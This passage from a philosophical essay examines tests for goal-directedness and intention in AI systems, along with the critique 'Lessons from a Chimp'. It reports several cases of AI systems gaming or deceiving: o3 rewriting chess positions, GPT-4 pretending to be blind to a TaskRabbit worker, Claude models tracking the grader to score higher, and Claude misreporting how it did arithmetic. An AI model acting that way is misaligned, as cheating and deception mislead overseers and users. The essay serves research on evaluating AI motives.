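*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

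and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

To test whether the mouse chooses right in order to get the cheese, an experimenter could leave the cheese where it is and make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the opposite way from its choice three times out of four. Now *p* is 0.25, so the mouse has a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right and a 0.70 chance if it chooses left. If the mouse gets used to the new ice and starts to choose left, it was choosing right because of where that took it. If it keeps choosing right, it may only have a habit of turning right or towards the smell of cheese.

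A thermostat fails this test. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The amoeba probably fails too, since it crawls towards folic acid even when this takes it to an empty pipette. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. By the same reasoning, the amoeba and the natural selection that shaped it would together count as an agent, which is close to Millikan's view that the amoeba's purposes come from its history.

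They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the weights stay fixed after training and the system cannot adapt to a new situation without further training. This is less true of language models. Their weights stay fixed too, but a model can respond to a change if someone describes it in the prompt.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the method because it can find an agent in one diagram of a situation but not in another, even though both describe essentially the same causes and effects. The paper replaces the yes-or-no answer with a scale, based on how accurately we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a goal. This is close to interpretationism, and it would let us say that a thermostat is slightly goal-directed.

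### Which results an agent intends

Even if a system is an agent, it may intend some results of its actions and merely foresee others. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a way to tell them apart. An agent that does *a* intends a certain outcome if there is some alternative, *b*, that would have been just as good for it had the outcome been guaranteed:

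value of *a* ≤ value of *b* with the outcome fixed as *a* would have made it

In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance money is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage is worth −4, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 6 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

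The definition also distinguishes between Anscombe's men at the pump. If the people in the house were certain to die anyway, the man who wants them dead could stop pumping, but the man who pumps for his wages would carry on.

Sometimes no single outcome is enough to motivate an action. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice donates to charity to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, but would not have donated for any one of these reasons alone. They therefore allow an agent to intend a set of outcomes together, as long as no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. This condition excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives but which did not affect her decision.

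Observers rarely know what an outcome is worth to a machine. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the system changes what it does when the outcome is held fixed. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that does what is best for its goals under every possible change and departs from its default behaviour only when it gains from it. No real system is so reliable, but they argue that GPT-4 came close enough for the test to be useful.

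Researchers have applied this test to programs that learned to play the video game CoinRun. In the usual training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of a program trained this way, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so it had not been running there to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many different places did not run on to the end when a coin was in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin. The two programs would have seemed to play equally well in the original levels.

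The researchers tested GPT-4 through conversation. They told it to make a user say "banana", and when the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that a banana was a good idea and stopped hinting. When the question mentioned an apple, it kept hinting at bananas. So it seems to have intended the user to say "banana" and not just to name a fruit.

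The test can go wrong, however. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Because its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the definition implies that it had intended to teach him how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that it may have known but given more weight to avoiding harm once C-4 was mentioned. In either case, the sentence that guarantees the outcome also gives the model other information. An experimenter could check for this by mentioning C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, its refusal would not depend on what the user already knew.

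A thermostat does better on this test than on Kenton and colleagues', because it leaves the heater off if the sun will warm the room anyway. To count it as intending the room to be warm, Ward and colleagues strictly require a change of *policy*, meaning the rule that links what a system detects to what it does, and the thermostat's policy is still "heat below 18 degrees". But GPT-4's weights also stay the same when the user mentions a banana, and an opponent could say that it has followed a single policy throughout: "hint at bananas until the user mentions one". For GPT-4, Ward and colleagues count any change in the meaning of its reply as a change of policy, and admit that it is unclear how far the idea of a policy applies to language models.

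It would be better to combine the two tests. Someone who wants a warm room leaves the heater off when the room is already warm, and also stops using it if it starts to cool the room. The thermostat keeps using the heater even when it cools the room. The more such changes a system copes with, the longer and stranger the single policy that an opponent has to ascribe to it, just as the list of exceptions keeps growing for the speaker who drops her *-s* to play a pirate.

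### Intention-like states inside a model

If a model's behaviour leaves its intentions in doubt, researchers can look for them inside the model. The philosopher Iwan Williams, interviewed in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, compares two kinds of state inside language models with five typical features of human intentions. Anscombe and Bratman had already stressed three of them: an intention is meant to change the world rather than describe it, it commits the agent to a choice, and it guides further planning. The other two are that an intention can concern the near or distant future, such as the next second or next summer, and that it can be as specific as a dance step or as abstract as getting a well-paid job.

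One of the two kinds comes from work by Eric Todd and colleagues on how models pick up a task from examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will answer "down". Todd and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a *function vector*, that helps produce such answers. When they inserted the pattern for opposites into a model processing only the word "common", the model answered "rare". Other patterns made it translate into Spanish or name a country's capital. A function vector is fairly abstract, since it concerns a type of task rather than a particular word, and it pushes the model towards doing that task.

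The other kind comes from the Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Claude might have improvised, choosing one word at a time and finding a rhyme when it reached the end, or it might have chosen the rhyme in advance. The couplet fits both hypotheses. But inside the model, a state that stands for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line. This state made the line more likely to end in "rabbit" and influenced the words leading up to it.

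Williams finds the results mixed. Both kinds of state cause behaviour and reach some way into the future, and the case for planning is fairly strong. If a state's function depends on its history, as a heart's does, he is less sure that the function of these states is to direct behaviour. A state that developed while the model was only learning to predict other people's texts may at first have helped it guess what a poet would write, and only later have come to guide the model's own writing.

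The states meet the criterion of commitment least well. An experimenter could test for commitment by strengthening the state for another rhyme, such as "habit", when Claude is halfway through the line. If Claude has settled on "rabbit", it should resist a slight push. Resistance alone would not show commitment, because a boulder also resists a slight push. Claude should also give up "rabbit" readily if the user asks for a poem without animals.

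On PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Williams sums up his findings by saying that models have states like intentions in many respects but different from human intentions in important ways. In another paper listed there, on whether AI can be an artist, he and his colleagues go further, arguing that at least some generative models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist needs.

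A state can also be active without directing what a model writes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told several versions of Claude to think about a certain word, or not to think about it. The state representing the word was stronger when they told a model to think about the word, but in most models the state was also somewhat active when they said not to. In older models, it was still active in the final layer, just before the output. In more recent ones, such as Claude Opus 4.1, it had faded by that layer, as if the model was representing the word with no tendency to write it.

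Researchers have also looked inside newer models for signs that they keep track of the grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found such signs in about 5 per cent of a sample of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, Anthropic found different internal states for tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and scored lower in training. This result fits well with the experiments on o3 because it links the model's scores to an internal state that concerns the grader. It does not show whether the model would favour the grader over a user if the two conflicted.

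*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares the route a model takes across a grid with the best possible route, and also examines the model's internal states. The model did worse as the grids got harder, but altering a grid without making it harder made little difference to its performance. A model that had only memorised routes should have had trouble with any alteration.

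### Washoe, Nim and the need for controls

People readily see aims in what they watch. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) mentions a classic experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers described pursuit, fear and escape. The temptation to see aims is much stronger when a model writes in the first person.

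Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that this temptation has already misled one field of research. They compare studies of whether AI systems secretly pursue their own aims with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new name for the swan, but she could have signed "water" because she saw water and "bird" because she saw a bird.

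The psychologist Herbert Terrace began with high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He recorded Nim's lessons and counted the signs, but after watching the videos for many hours he realised that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. One 16-sign utterance consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

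Summerfield and colleagues think that many studies of AI motives rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, leave unclear what would count as evidence for their claims, and describe their results in language that assumes the systems have beliefs and aims. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep machines out. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for GPT-4.

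Summerfield and colleagues object to how a study of chess defined cheating. The study reported that o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games against a strong chess program, and they accept that this was cheating. But the study's definition also included unexpected moves, on the ground that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although such moves may just be bad ones.

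They also suggest a control. In many experiments, researchers give a model one goal, show it information that favours another, and find that it sometimes pursues the second. This sounds alarming when the scenario involves sabotage. The control would repeat the experiment with a harmless choice, such as telling the model to recommend one dessert and also informing it that another is better. If the model wavered just as often, the original result would show only that models waver when their instructions conflict.

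Their most philosophical argument is about who has the aims. A good actor can play a gangster convincingly, even when improvising, and we learn nothing from this about what the actor wants. Summerfield and colleagues think a model is similar, because a prompt can make it play almost any part. This is a good reason not to infer a model's aims from one elaborate story. The argument is less persuasive if the model behaves the same way across many ordinary tasks that do not ask it to play anyone, just as people would begin to worry about an actor who also behaved like a gangster in everyday life.

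### Replies, and studies with better controls

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the reply that a single case is enough if we want to know the worst a system can do. They answer with the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. To know whether she is cheating, we have to see whether she keeps doing it. Their answer is right about aims, but a single case can still prove that a model is *able* to do something. If a model once writes a working program to break into a bank, we know it can, whatever its aim was.

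Another reply is that we should accept weaker evidence because the danger is so great. Summerfield and colleagues object that how bad something would be has no bearing on whether it is true. However, people can take precautions against something they think unlikely. A homeowner can buy fire insurance without believing that her house will burn down. So someone who finds the evidence about AI motives weak may still have good reason to act on it, as long as she does not describe it as strong.

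Defenders of the research also point out that models sometimes write down what they are trying to do while they reason. Summerfield and colleagues call this suggestive, but say that written reasoning may reflect only part of what produces the answer. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 supports this point. Summerfield and colleagues give more weight to the reply that AI develops much faster than chimpanzees do. They accept that a quick report is sometimes justified, because results might be out of date if researchers waited until they had run every possible control.

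Højmark and colleagues meet most of these demands, although three of them helped write a 2024 paper that Summerfield and colleagues criticise repeatedly. They compare opposite conditions and report rates over hundreds of runs. They use European law as a control because they expected it to matter little to a model writing code. They also tried the method on models whose aims they knew, and on cheating models that other people had trained. Their main results do not depend on a menacing story, since the choice between single and double quotation marks is as harmless as the choice between desserts. They print some striking passages of the models' reasoning, but they label these as cherry-picked and do not rest their case on them.

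The experiment on thinking about a word also has a proper comparison, since the researchers gave opposite instructions and measured the same internal state each time. So does the study of the grid, which measures the model against the best possible route. Ward and colleagues' conversations with GPT-4 predate the criticism and are closer to anecdotes. The apple condition is a good control for the banana condition, but they show only one conversation for each, and a model that picks its words partly by chance might have replied differently the next time.

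Summerfield and colleagues compare Nim's signing to the way a model cheats for a high score. The comparison is apt, but it limits what their criticism can prove, because Terrace never denied that Nim had aims. Terrace's mundane explanation was that Nim signed to get food and tickles, although his trainers had hoped he was talking to them.
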